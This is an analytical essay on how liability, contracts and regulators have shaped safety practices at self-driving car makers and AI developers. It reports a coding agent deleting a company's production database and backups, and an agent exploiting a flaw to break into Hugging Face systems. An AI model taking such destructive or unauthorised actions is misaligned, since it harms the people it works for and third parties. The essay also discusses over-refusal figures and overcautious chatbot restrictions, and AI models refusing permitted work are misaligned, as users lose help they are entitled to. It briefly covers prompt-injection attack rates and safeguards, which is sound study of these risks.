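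Critics object most to the cap. A disaster could cost far more than $16bn. Compensation and clean-up outside Japan's Fukushima plant have cost more than $100bn, by official estimates. Victims or taxpayers bear any loss above the cap, so the cap is a subsidy for nuclear power. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at only about $600,000 a year for each reactor, but some academic estimates are many times higher. The estimates differ so much because nobody knows how likely a very rare accident is.

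The cap also weakens the incentive to prevent the largest accidents. Congress originally intended the Act to cover reactors licensed during a ten-year period, but has kept extending it, most recently to 2065.

Supporters can reply that nuclear operators have other strong reasons to be careful. A federal agency licenses and inspects their plants, and a meltdown destroys a reactor worth billions of dollars. An AI developer has no comparable licence to lose, and a disaster would not damage its model. Copying the cap without the inspections would therefore be a mistake.

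A pool of AI developers would also be harder to run. American reactors are similar enough for operators to learn from each other, and most don't compete for the same customers. AI developers are direct rivals who would be reluctant to show each other their models and safety tests, so an independent inspector would probably have to check them.

### The deleted database

Developers can also use contracts to leave losses with their customers. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the working database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental businesses manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor's, running on Claude Opus 4.6. He said that a single request from the agent to Railway, which hosted the data, erased both the database and its backups.

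The deletion took about nine seconds and led to 30 hours of disruption. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the data has since been restored. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it".

Contracts for business software often leave the customer with most of the loss. The seller typically provides the software "as is", refuses to pay for lost data or profits, and caps its total liability at the fees for a set period, such as a year. Suppose a startup pays $200 a month for a coding agent that does $100,000 of damage. With a cap of one year's fees, the startup can recover at most $2,400. The developer would save at most 2.4 cents in damages for each dollar of this harm it prevented.

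Such terms are arguably reasonable between businesses. The customer knows how valuable its data is, and it can keep a backup that the agent can't reach. If the developer had to cover every customer's worst loss, it would have to charge a hobbyist extra for the risk that a bank creates. Customers also notice deleted data, and Crane's post went viral, so Cursor had a commercial reason to respond even if it owed him nothing.

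The argument assumes that customers understand the risk when they sign. A startup that has never seen an agent delete a database may not think to ask about that risk, and has little power to negotiate. In many American states, courts won't enforce a liability cap if the seller was grossly negligent, but gross negligence is difficult to prove.

PocketOS's customers had contracts with PocketOS that might limit their claims against it, but those contracts didn't make them parties to Cursor's terms. A driver who had reserved a car was another step removed from Cursor and would count as a third party.

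Suppose an agent had instead erased a warning that one of the cars had faulty brakes, and the driver was hurt in a crash. A liability cap in the developer's terms wouldn't limit the driver's claim for the injury, but the driver would still have to prove carelessness or a defect. If the only loss was a ruined holiday, the rule against claims for purely financial loss would probably block a negligence claim, whatever the contracts said.

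A contract can still change who ultimately bears the cost. Under an indemnity, one party promises to repay another for certain claims. If the injured driver won $1m from the developer, an indemnity could let the developer recover that money from the startup. But if the startup had only $200,000, the developer would bear the other $800,000. If the customer were rich enough to repay the full $1m, the developer would have much less reason to improve the agent. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would forbid shifting the cost this way for catastrophic harm.

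Developers can also indemnify their customers. Since 2023, several AI companies have promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. A similar promise covering an agent's actions would give the developer a direct reason to prevent harm.

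## What did makers of self-driving cars change?

A software company can use a contract to make its customers bear losses, but a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car has not signed a contract with the car's maker. Self-driving cars have the longest record on public roads of any autonomous agents, and other drivers can see how much risk the cars take from how boldly they drive.

### Driving more boldly

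For years, robotaxis from Waymo, which Google's parent company owns, let almost everyone else go first. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes cars that had begun to pull away quickly at four-way stops and squeeze past obstacles. Police stopped one after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Waymo told Bindley that it had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupt traffic and it needed the change to expand in San Francisco. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) reports that Waymo denied deliberately making the cars bend rules.

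One of Waymo's examples is a delivery truck that blocks the lane. A car can cross a double yellow line to go around it, or wait and hold up everyone behind. Suppose waiting would cost ten people $1 each in lost time, and going around causes a $200,000 crash once in 100,000 attempts, or $2 on average. Going around is then the better choice. But a strictly liable company would pay the $2 and could charge its one passenger for only $1 of saved time, so it would make the car wait.

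Negligence law can reward hesitation too. If a robotaxi brakes for no good reason and another car runs into it, courts usually blame the driver behind. On its safety page, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up about half of the injury crashes that remain. Some may involve a Waymo that stopped unexpectedly. If so, slightly bolder driving could be safer.

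Crash statistics leave out most of the harm that overly cautious cars do. During a mass shooting in Austin, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes, and such delays rarely appear in the data companies must report (thevergetoday, 2026). California addressed such delays by regulation. Under rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, emergency officials can tell a company to get its cars out of an area within two minutes, and a company whose cars don't comply may lose its permit.

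Tesla lets drivers choose how aggressively its cars drive. In October 2025, it added "Sloth" and "Mad Max" profiles to Full Self-Driving, which despite its name is a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. Mad Max brings "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing "Hurry" profile, according to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, asked Tesla for information. The agency also said that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving, as Carrier Management (2025) reports. If courts also held drivers fully responsible for damages, Tesla could sell faster driving while its customers and anyone they hit bore the added risk.

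Regulators had already gotten Tesla to remove one risky setting. Some of Tesla's earlier driving profiles let cars roll through certain four-way stops at up to 5.6 mph when nobody seemed to be near. In February 2022, after talks with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries from rolling stops, so damages can't have prompted the change.

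### Uber and its safety driver

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television show.

Federal investigators found that Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, partly because Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. After the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to avoid needless hard stops, which made the ride smoother but increased the danger in a real emergency. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and had cut the staff in each car from two to one.

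| | Uber | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' view | Poor risk assessment and supervision contributed to the crash | Failure to watch the road was the immediate cause |
| Criminal case | A prosecutor found no basis for charges in 2019 | Charged with negligent homicide in 2020 |
| Outcome | Confidential settlement with Herzberg's family within two weeks | Guilty plea to endangerment in 2023, three years' probation |

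Prosecuting Vasquez gave other safety drivers a reason to pay attention, but people find it hard to stay alert while they watch a machine that rarely fails. *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (Coren, 2018) reports that three months after the Uber crash, a Waymo safety driver fell asleep, accidentally turned off the software and crashed. Uber was in a much better position than Vasquez to reduce this risk, for example by putting a second person in the car.

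Uber did so when it resumed tests in Pittsburgh that December. It also kept the cars below 25 mph at first, turned the Volvo's emergency braking back on and removed the one-second delay. These were very probably genuine safety improvements, since none of them stopped Uber's research.

The settlement is unlikely to have been the main reason. Uber spent $457m on self-driving cars and similar research in 2018, so even a $10m payment would have been about 2% of that. Losing permission to test threatened the whole programme. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but the company had already stopped them everywhere, so publicity and fear for its reputation were also part of the reason. Uber sold the self-driving unit in 2020.

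### Cruise after October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump because it clears the road, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

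| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| 26 October 2023 | Cruise stopped driverless rides across the country |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed how they respond after a collision |
| First half of 2024 | News reports put a settlement with the woman at $8m to $12m |
| December 2024 | GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis |

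The expected damages were large enough to justify the software change. Cruise estimated that without it, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At $10m per collision, that is 10 cents to $1 per mile, far more than a software update costs per mile across a large fleet. But Cruise made the change months before the reported settlement, when it also needed to win back its permits. It must have expected a claim, so it had reason to make the change both to avoid damages and to satisfy regulators.

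The suspension of Cruise's permits had a much clearer effect, ending its driverless service in California overnight. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had given Cruise permission to charge passengers only two years earlier (California DMV, 2021). The DMV said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It accused Cruise of not showing officials the part of the video where the car dragged the woman, which Cruise disputed. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The threat of losing its licence for hiding an incident gives a company a stronger reason to report the next one than a fine of that size does.

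GM's withdrawal was mostly a business decision. It had put more than $10bn into Cruise, about a thousand times the reported settlement, and said it was leaving because of the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market. By then Cruise had resumed supervised tests in several cities, so the suspension hadn't forced GM to leave, though it had delayed any profit by at least a year. GM moved some of Cruise's technology and staff into its driver-assistance work. The withdrawal made the roads safer only if whoever drove the passengers instead was less dangerous than Cruise's cars.

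### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, another of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it as the car went through a junction at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held the driver, McGee, 67% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and Tesla 33%. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reports that the jury partly blamed Autopilot for letting McGee take his eyes off the road and for not warning him that the road was ending. The law firm Hanson Bridgett describes how the compensation was divided between the victims.

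| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's parents | $59m |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70m |
| Tesla's 33% share of that $129m | About $43m |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla alone | $200m |
| Tesla's total | About $243m |

Without the punitive damages, a design that prevented the crash would have saved Tesla $43m while preventing $129m of harm. With them, it would have saved Tesla 1.9 times the $129m. That multiple would be about right if Tesla otherwise avoided paying for roughly half of the harm it could prevent. Nobody knows the true share, and the jury set the punitive damages to punish Tesla rather than to reach a particular multiple.

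Tesla had refused to settle for $60m, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom declined to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cut would reduce Tesla's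 total to about $170m. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to any duty to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. If the court agreed, carmakers would have less reason to add a useful safeguard before their rivals did.

Tesla doesn't appear to have announced any change to its cars in response to the verdict, and it released Mad Max about two months later. The best-documented changes followed pressure from regulators:

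- In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to give inattentive Autopilot drivers more warnings. NHTSA later questioned whether the warnings worked, because crashes continued.
- In early 2026, Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing. The state's DMV had found the name misleading and threatened to suspend sales for 30 days. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) links to a report that Tesla had avoided the suspension.

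Tesla also stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in North America in January 2026. The verdict may have contributed, but the company was also trying to sell more subscriptions to Full Self-Driving.

The verdict had a clearer effect on how Tesla handles lawsuits. Tesla began to settle pending cases faster, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). In one case, a car on Autopilot hit a fire engine in 2023, killing the car's driver. The judge called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed the fraud claims to continue, but Tesla settled confidentially before a jury could hear them. Settlements compensate victims sooner, but they can also keep evidence about the design out of public view. A lobbying firm also worked for Tesla in Florida on liability for driver-assistance systems, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). A bill there to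 limit makers' liability failed in March 2026.

### Making the company responsible from the start

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles in advance much of what the Tesla jury had to decide. Before a car can legally drive itself, a company has to take responsibility for how it drives. Regulators can fine that company, order it to make changes or withdraw the car's authorisation. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but must take over when the car signals them to.

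The Act requires authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Companies and some senior managers can face prosecution for withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false information. Marketing that could make people think an ordinary driver-assistance system is self-driving can also be a crime.

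In Britain, a 2018 Act lets victims claim compensation from the car's insurer without proving that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker, but it needs a legal ground, such as carelessness or a defect. The maker is therefore less certain to pay than the insurer, and most of the pressure on design comes from the regulator.

The British rules would not have given immunity to either driver in the American cases, because Vasquez was testing an unfinished system and McGee was supervising a driver-assistance system. The British government does not plan to bring the full scheme into force until the second half of 2027, so nobody can yet measure its effect on safety.

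Some carmakers have accepted responsibility without such a law, usually where they expected little harm. Mercedes-Benz did so for Drive Pilot, which drivers in Germany could use from 2022 without watching the road. At first, it worked only on suitable motorways in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h. In 2025, the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to pay for accidents that its automatic parking caused in China. Volvo went further in 2015 and promised to accept responsibility for any of its cars in self-driving mode, but it has yet to sell one that drives without supervision.

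These promises are evidence that the makers were confident in their products, but they don't prove that liability made the products safer. The narrow limits reduced the risk but also made the systems less useful. Mercedes reportedly left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class in 2026 because too few customers wanted it.

### Waymo's record

Waymo runs its own fleet without anyone in the driver's seat, so it can't blame a customer for looking away. It is both the developer and the deployer. Its safety record is very good:

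| Source | Distance without a driver | Type of crash | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271 million miles, to June 2026 | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | The same | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| IIHS | 50 million miles, 2021–24 | Serious enough to report to police | 68% fewer |
| IIHS | The same | Any injury | 81% fewer |

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers, leaving out minor scrapes that a human driver wouldn't normally report. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The researchers couldn't calculate rates for other robotaxi companies, because those companies don't publish how many driverless miles they drive.

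Waymo's bolder driving has not visibly made it more dangerous. In December 2025, it reported 91% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and by June 2026 it reported 95% fewer. But both figures cover its whole history, and serious crashes are so rare that the later figure is based on about three of them. Waymo also improved its software in other ways during this period.

Researchers can't tell how much the threat of damages contributed to this record, because no company similar to Waymo operates without that threat. Waymo also saw Cruise, another robotaxi company, collapse after losing regulators' trust.

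### California's freeway ban

Waymo's safety page compares its cars with human drivers but leaves out freeways, where the company has had more trouble. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides and updated its software in a recall, described in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026). It returned to freeways in late July.

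The repair didn't prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department had already imposed restrictions and required corrective action after the May incidents.

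Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so nobody had an obvious claim for damages, but the regulator could still act on the danger. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order doesn't apply, but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

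Such a ban could be too cautious if it moves passengers into human-driven cars that crash more often. To find out, the DMV would need crash rates for Waymo and human drivers on the same freeways, and a count of how often Waymo's cars came close to construction workers.

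## What have AI developers changed so far?

Makers of self-driving cars changed their designs mostly because regulators pressed them to. Chatbots offer another test of how liability affects developers, because families began suing over deaths in October 2024, almost two years before LASST sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

### Character.AI and its teenage users

In her suit over the suicide of her son Sewell, Megan Garcia accused Character.AI of negligence and of selling a defective product. Within a day of the filing, the company announced that it would make under-18s less likely to encounter sensitive content, tell users when they had spent an hour in the app, and remind them more clearly that its characters were not real people. These changes would take more than a day to build, so Character.AI had probably begun the work earlier, perhaps because it expected a claim.

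| Date | Pressure on the company | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Model changes for under-18s, time notices, clearer disclaimers |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue, alleging that chatbots encouraged self-harm and violence | A separate model for teenagers, then weekly reports for parents |
| September 2025 | More families sue, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, opens a study | No major change that month |
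| October 2025 | California enacts a chatbot law, and two senators propose a national ban on companion chatbots for minors | Announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |

Character.AI's last and largest change was to end open-ended chat for teenagers on 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company first limited them to two hours of chat a day, and that it also introduced a system to check users' ages. Teenagers can still make videos and stories with the characters.

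Character.AI said it decided to end open-ended chats for under-18s in response to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) also mentions pressure from lawmakers and a "raft of lawsuits".

Fear of damages or of stricter laws explains the ban better than the new California law's requirements do. The law requires reminders to take breaks and a plan for responding to suicidal users, but it doesn't require companies to shut minors out. The effects of legislation and liability are hard to separate, though, because the law also lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

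The ban took away something teenagers valued, and Sherwood News describes how upset they were. Dataconomy reports that use by under-18s had already fallen after the earlier safety measures. Age checks can also exclude adults by mistake. Sherwood News cites an estimate that 52% of the site's American visitors were aged 18 to 24, twice ChatGPT's share, so many adult users are close to the cut-off.

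None of these figures measures harm. Suppose 500,000 teenagers each bring the company $10 a year, for a total of $5m, and their chats lead to one $10m claim a year. The company gains by banning them, however much they benefit from the chats. If each teenager gets $50 of benefit a year, the ban sacrifices $25m of benefit to prevent $10m of harm and is over-cautious. But if the chats lead to $10m of harm to each of three families a year and only one sues, the ban prevents $30m of harm and is worthwhile. Some teenagers will also switch to other chatbots, which may be safer or more dangerous. Without data on these points, we can't tell whether the ban is over-cautious.

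### OpenAI's parental controls

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was defective and the company negligent. OpenAI announced plans for parental controls the same day and released them on 29 September. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress.

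OpenAI said that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis had made it important to share its plans now, so the suit, or the publicity around it, probably influenced at least the timing.

The controls protect only teenagers whose parents set them up. They may also help OpenAI in court by moving some responsibility to parents. In its answer to the Raines' suit, the company pointed out that its terms forbid under-18s to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent. The alerts could save lives, but the controls are undetermined for now because classing them would require figures on how many families use them and how often an alert leads to help.

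The evidence is better for a change OpenAI made to the model itself. In October 2025, the company estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of possible suicidal planning. After it retrained the model with advice from clinicians, the share of replies that met its standards in difficult test conversations about self-harm rose from 77% to 91%.

OpenAI set those standards itself, and a better reply doesn't always prevent a death. Still, the failure rate fell by more than half, apparently with little downside for other users, so the change probably improved safety. Its cause is less clear, because it came two months after the Raines sued and one month after the FTC began studying OpenAI's chatbot.

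These changes did not stop the lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by citing OpenAI's page on parental controls and responding "Not so". According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state wants the court to declare the sale of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance and to stop OpenAI from collecting minors' data without parental consent. Another group of state attorneys general sued on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

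Both suits rely on consumer-protection law, which penalises misleading claims. Florida, for example, objects to advertisements that assured parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. A company can respond by making its product safer or by promising less. Promising less costs almost nothing, but it lowers harm only if parents notice and supervise their children more closely.

### The safeguards on agents

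In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic launched web-browsing agents with similar safeguards. The table lists the safeguards each company described at the time.

| | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Anthropic's Claude for Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The user can take over the browser or stop the task | The user allows or refuses access to each website |
| Confirmation | Before actions with real consequences, such as purchases | Before purchases, publishing or sharing personal data |
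| Supervision | The user must watch some tasks, such as sending email | Some checks remain even if the user lets the agent act alone |
| Blocked activities | High-risk tasks such as bank transfers | Whole categories of website, including financial services |

Most of these settings protect the user's money, email and personal data, and few are meant to protect strangers. ChatGPT agent's rule on real consequences might have led it to ask before cancelling someone else's gym reservation, but Andrew would probably have said yes. This pattern fits commercial pressure better than tort law, because customers notice an unwanted purchase but are much less likely to notice harm to a stranger.

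Confirmation prompts also depend on the person reading them. In OpenAI's tests, an earlier agent called Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. Anthropic's paid testers caught dangerous steps only 13.6% of the time. If users did no better, the prompts would stop about 13% of dangerous steps. It is therefore unclear how much the prompts reduce harm. They could make a rare, important purchase safer but mostly protect the developer from liability on routine steps.

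Anthropic reported a clearer gain against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or email. The share of test attacks that succeeded against Claude for Chrome fell from 23.6% to 11.2% after Anthropic added new safeguards, which is very probably a real safety improvement. Blocking all financial sites is harder to judge, because it prevents some expensive mistakes but also stops users from delegating harmless tasks such as downloading a bank statement.

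Developers have restricted coding agents in different ways. OpenAI launched its Codex agent in May 2025 without internet access during tasks, but soon let users turn access on. Anthropic's Claude Code now uses an automated check for harmful commands by default. Blocking internet access works even if the agent's judgement is poor, but it also prevents the agent from looking up documentation or installing software. An automated check allows more useful work but sometimes misses a harmful command.

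The companies introduced the browser and Codex safeguards about a year before the Hugging Face breach, so neither that incident nor LASST's suit could have caused them. The companies may have expected legal claims, but they also had customers to reassure.

After the breach, OpenAI slowed its research to add safeguards, and Anthropic searched its own test records for similar intrusions. Anthropic's search was a worthwhile safety improvement if it led to tighter tests, since a review costs little compared with the harm of another break-in. It is unclear whether OpenAI's slowdown was worthwhile, because that depends on what the new safeguards prevent. Neither company was necessarily responding to the threat of damages, since the breach had embarrassed the whole industry and officials were demanding action. For example, the White House task force demanded immediate disclosure in October after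 an incident involving Anthropic and government systems (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to publish a prospectus describing its risks. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

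Anthropic expects that customers and users may sue over what rogue agents do, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), which describes a version from September. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that the company's agents can work for days with deep access to a customer's systems, and might delete data or make payments that are difficult to reverse. Anthropic lists three open legal questions:

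- whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else
- whether the law would treat AI systems like online platforms, which American law shields from many claims over what their users post
- when an agent's action legally binds the person or business that deployed it

The company also warned that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate". Its commercial terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, generally limit damages to the fees a customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses, including lost profits and data. Such limits are usual in business software contracts.

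Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using its services or its agents' "Actions" to gain unauthorised access to any system. If a user in Andrew's position had agreed to those terms, Anthropic could argue that he broke them, even though the agent found the flaw and chose to use it. Such a term is defensive unless it leads users to give safer instructions, because it can put the user in breach of contract without changing how the agent behaves.

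Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus because shareholders can sue over a serious omission. The warnings show that Anthropic takes claims over agents seriously, but not that it built its agents differently as a result. The company has other reasons to be careful. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Ortutay reports that Anthropic also fears that a serious accident at any leading developer would bring a public backlash and strict new rules for all of them.

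*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) covers Anthropic's warning about agents together with LASST's lawsuit against OpenAI, but the lawsuit cannot have prompted the warning. Reuters described the warning on 30 September, one day after LASST sued, so Anthropic must have drafted it before the suit.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The FTC has examined AI safety in two recent inquiries, one about chatbots and a later one about safety incidents. In the first, in September 2025, it ordered Character.AI's maker, OpenAI and five other companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The FTC (2025) says it used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose. But the companies still had to describe their safeguards to an agency that could later take them to court,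 which gave them a reason to have safeguards in place.

The second inquiry could lead to a case. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC began it in the summer of 2026. On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI each more than 50 pages of demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. People at other AI companies received similar demands.

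Anthropic told investors that this investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The statement links a legal proceeding to a product's design unusually directly, but it is a forecast, and the pressure comes from a regulator rather than a victim seeking damages.

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This test is close to the Hand formula but adds the requirement that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the harm. If a user could have prevented the harm by rejecting a prompt, the company can argue that it was avoidable. Companies could therefore benefit from using approval prompts that few people read. People other than the user, such as a stranger on a waiting list, get no prompt and so can't avoid harm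 this way.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has dismissed the idea that agents "break loose" on their own. He suggested that the developers or users who instruct them would be liable, according to the Free Press Journal, but he also asked whether an innocent user should answer for something nobody foresaw. The FTC usually settles with companies through orders that can last 20 years and require outside audits. Such an order could affect an agent's safeguards for much longer than a single payment to a victim would.

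### Do models refuse too much?

If liability made developers too cautious, one symptom would be models that refuse harmless requests. Researchers and companies have measured this in several ways:

| Year | System | Harmless requests or actions it refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Meta's Llama 2, with its original standard instructions | 38% |
| 2023 | The same model without those instructions | 14% |
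| 2025 | A Claude model with an added filter against weapons questions | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter |
| 2026 | Claude Code's strict first-stage check | 8.5% |
| 2026 | Claude Code's full check | 0.4% |

The rows are not directly comparable. The 2023 test, XSTest, used 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program). The later figures come from ordinary use, where few requests look suspicious. Even so, they are some evidence that a modern system can refuse dangerous requests without refusing many harmless ones. In tests, for example, Anthropic's weapons filter cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. The filter probably did improve safety, although it also increased computing costs by about 24%.

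Llama 2's refusals came more than a year before Garcia sued Character.AI, so the chatbot suits can't have caused them. Meta could have feared other claims, but fear of bad publicity is at least as likely an explanation. When Anthropic put weapons filters on a new model in May 2025, it cited its own safety policy, which requires stronger protection once a model might help somebody build a chemical or biological weapon.

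The best candidate for over-caution is ChatGPT's mental health restrictions. In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had made the chatbot fairly restrictive out of concern for users' mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. He planned to relax the restrictions for adults. He spoke seven weeks after the Raines sued, but he gave the seriousness of the issue as the reason for the restrictions and didn't mention the suit. His statement confirms that the restrictions made ChatGPT worse for many users, but it doesn't show that this outweighed the harm they prevented, so whether they were over-cautious is also undetermined.

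The Raines' suit puts pressure on OpenAI to make its model refuse more often. In an amended complaint that October, they alleged that the company had dropped a rule to refuse conversations about suicide and told the model to keep talking instead. If a court accepts that argument, a developer will be safer legally if its model ends such conversations, because a family would then have no harmful reply to show a jury. That could be worse for a suicidal person who has nobody else to talk to.

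Researchers could separate legal pressure from other causes by comparing how chatbots handle different subjects. Families can sue over a chatbot's advice on self-harm, while questions about biological weapons have so far produced few private claims. If needless refusals rose after the *Garcia* ruling in May 2025 for self-harm but not for biological weapons, liability would be a plausible cause, although publicity about suicides could have the same effect. The companies' internal messages would be stronger evidence. The Raines and Florida may obtain OpenAI's messages through their lawsuits, unless the company settles first, as Character.AI did with Garcia.
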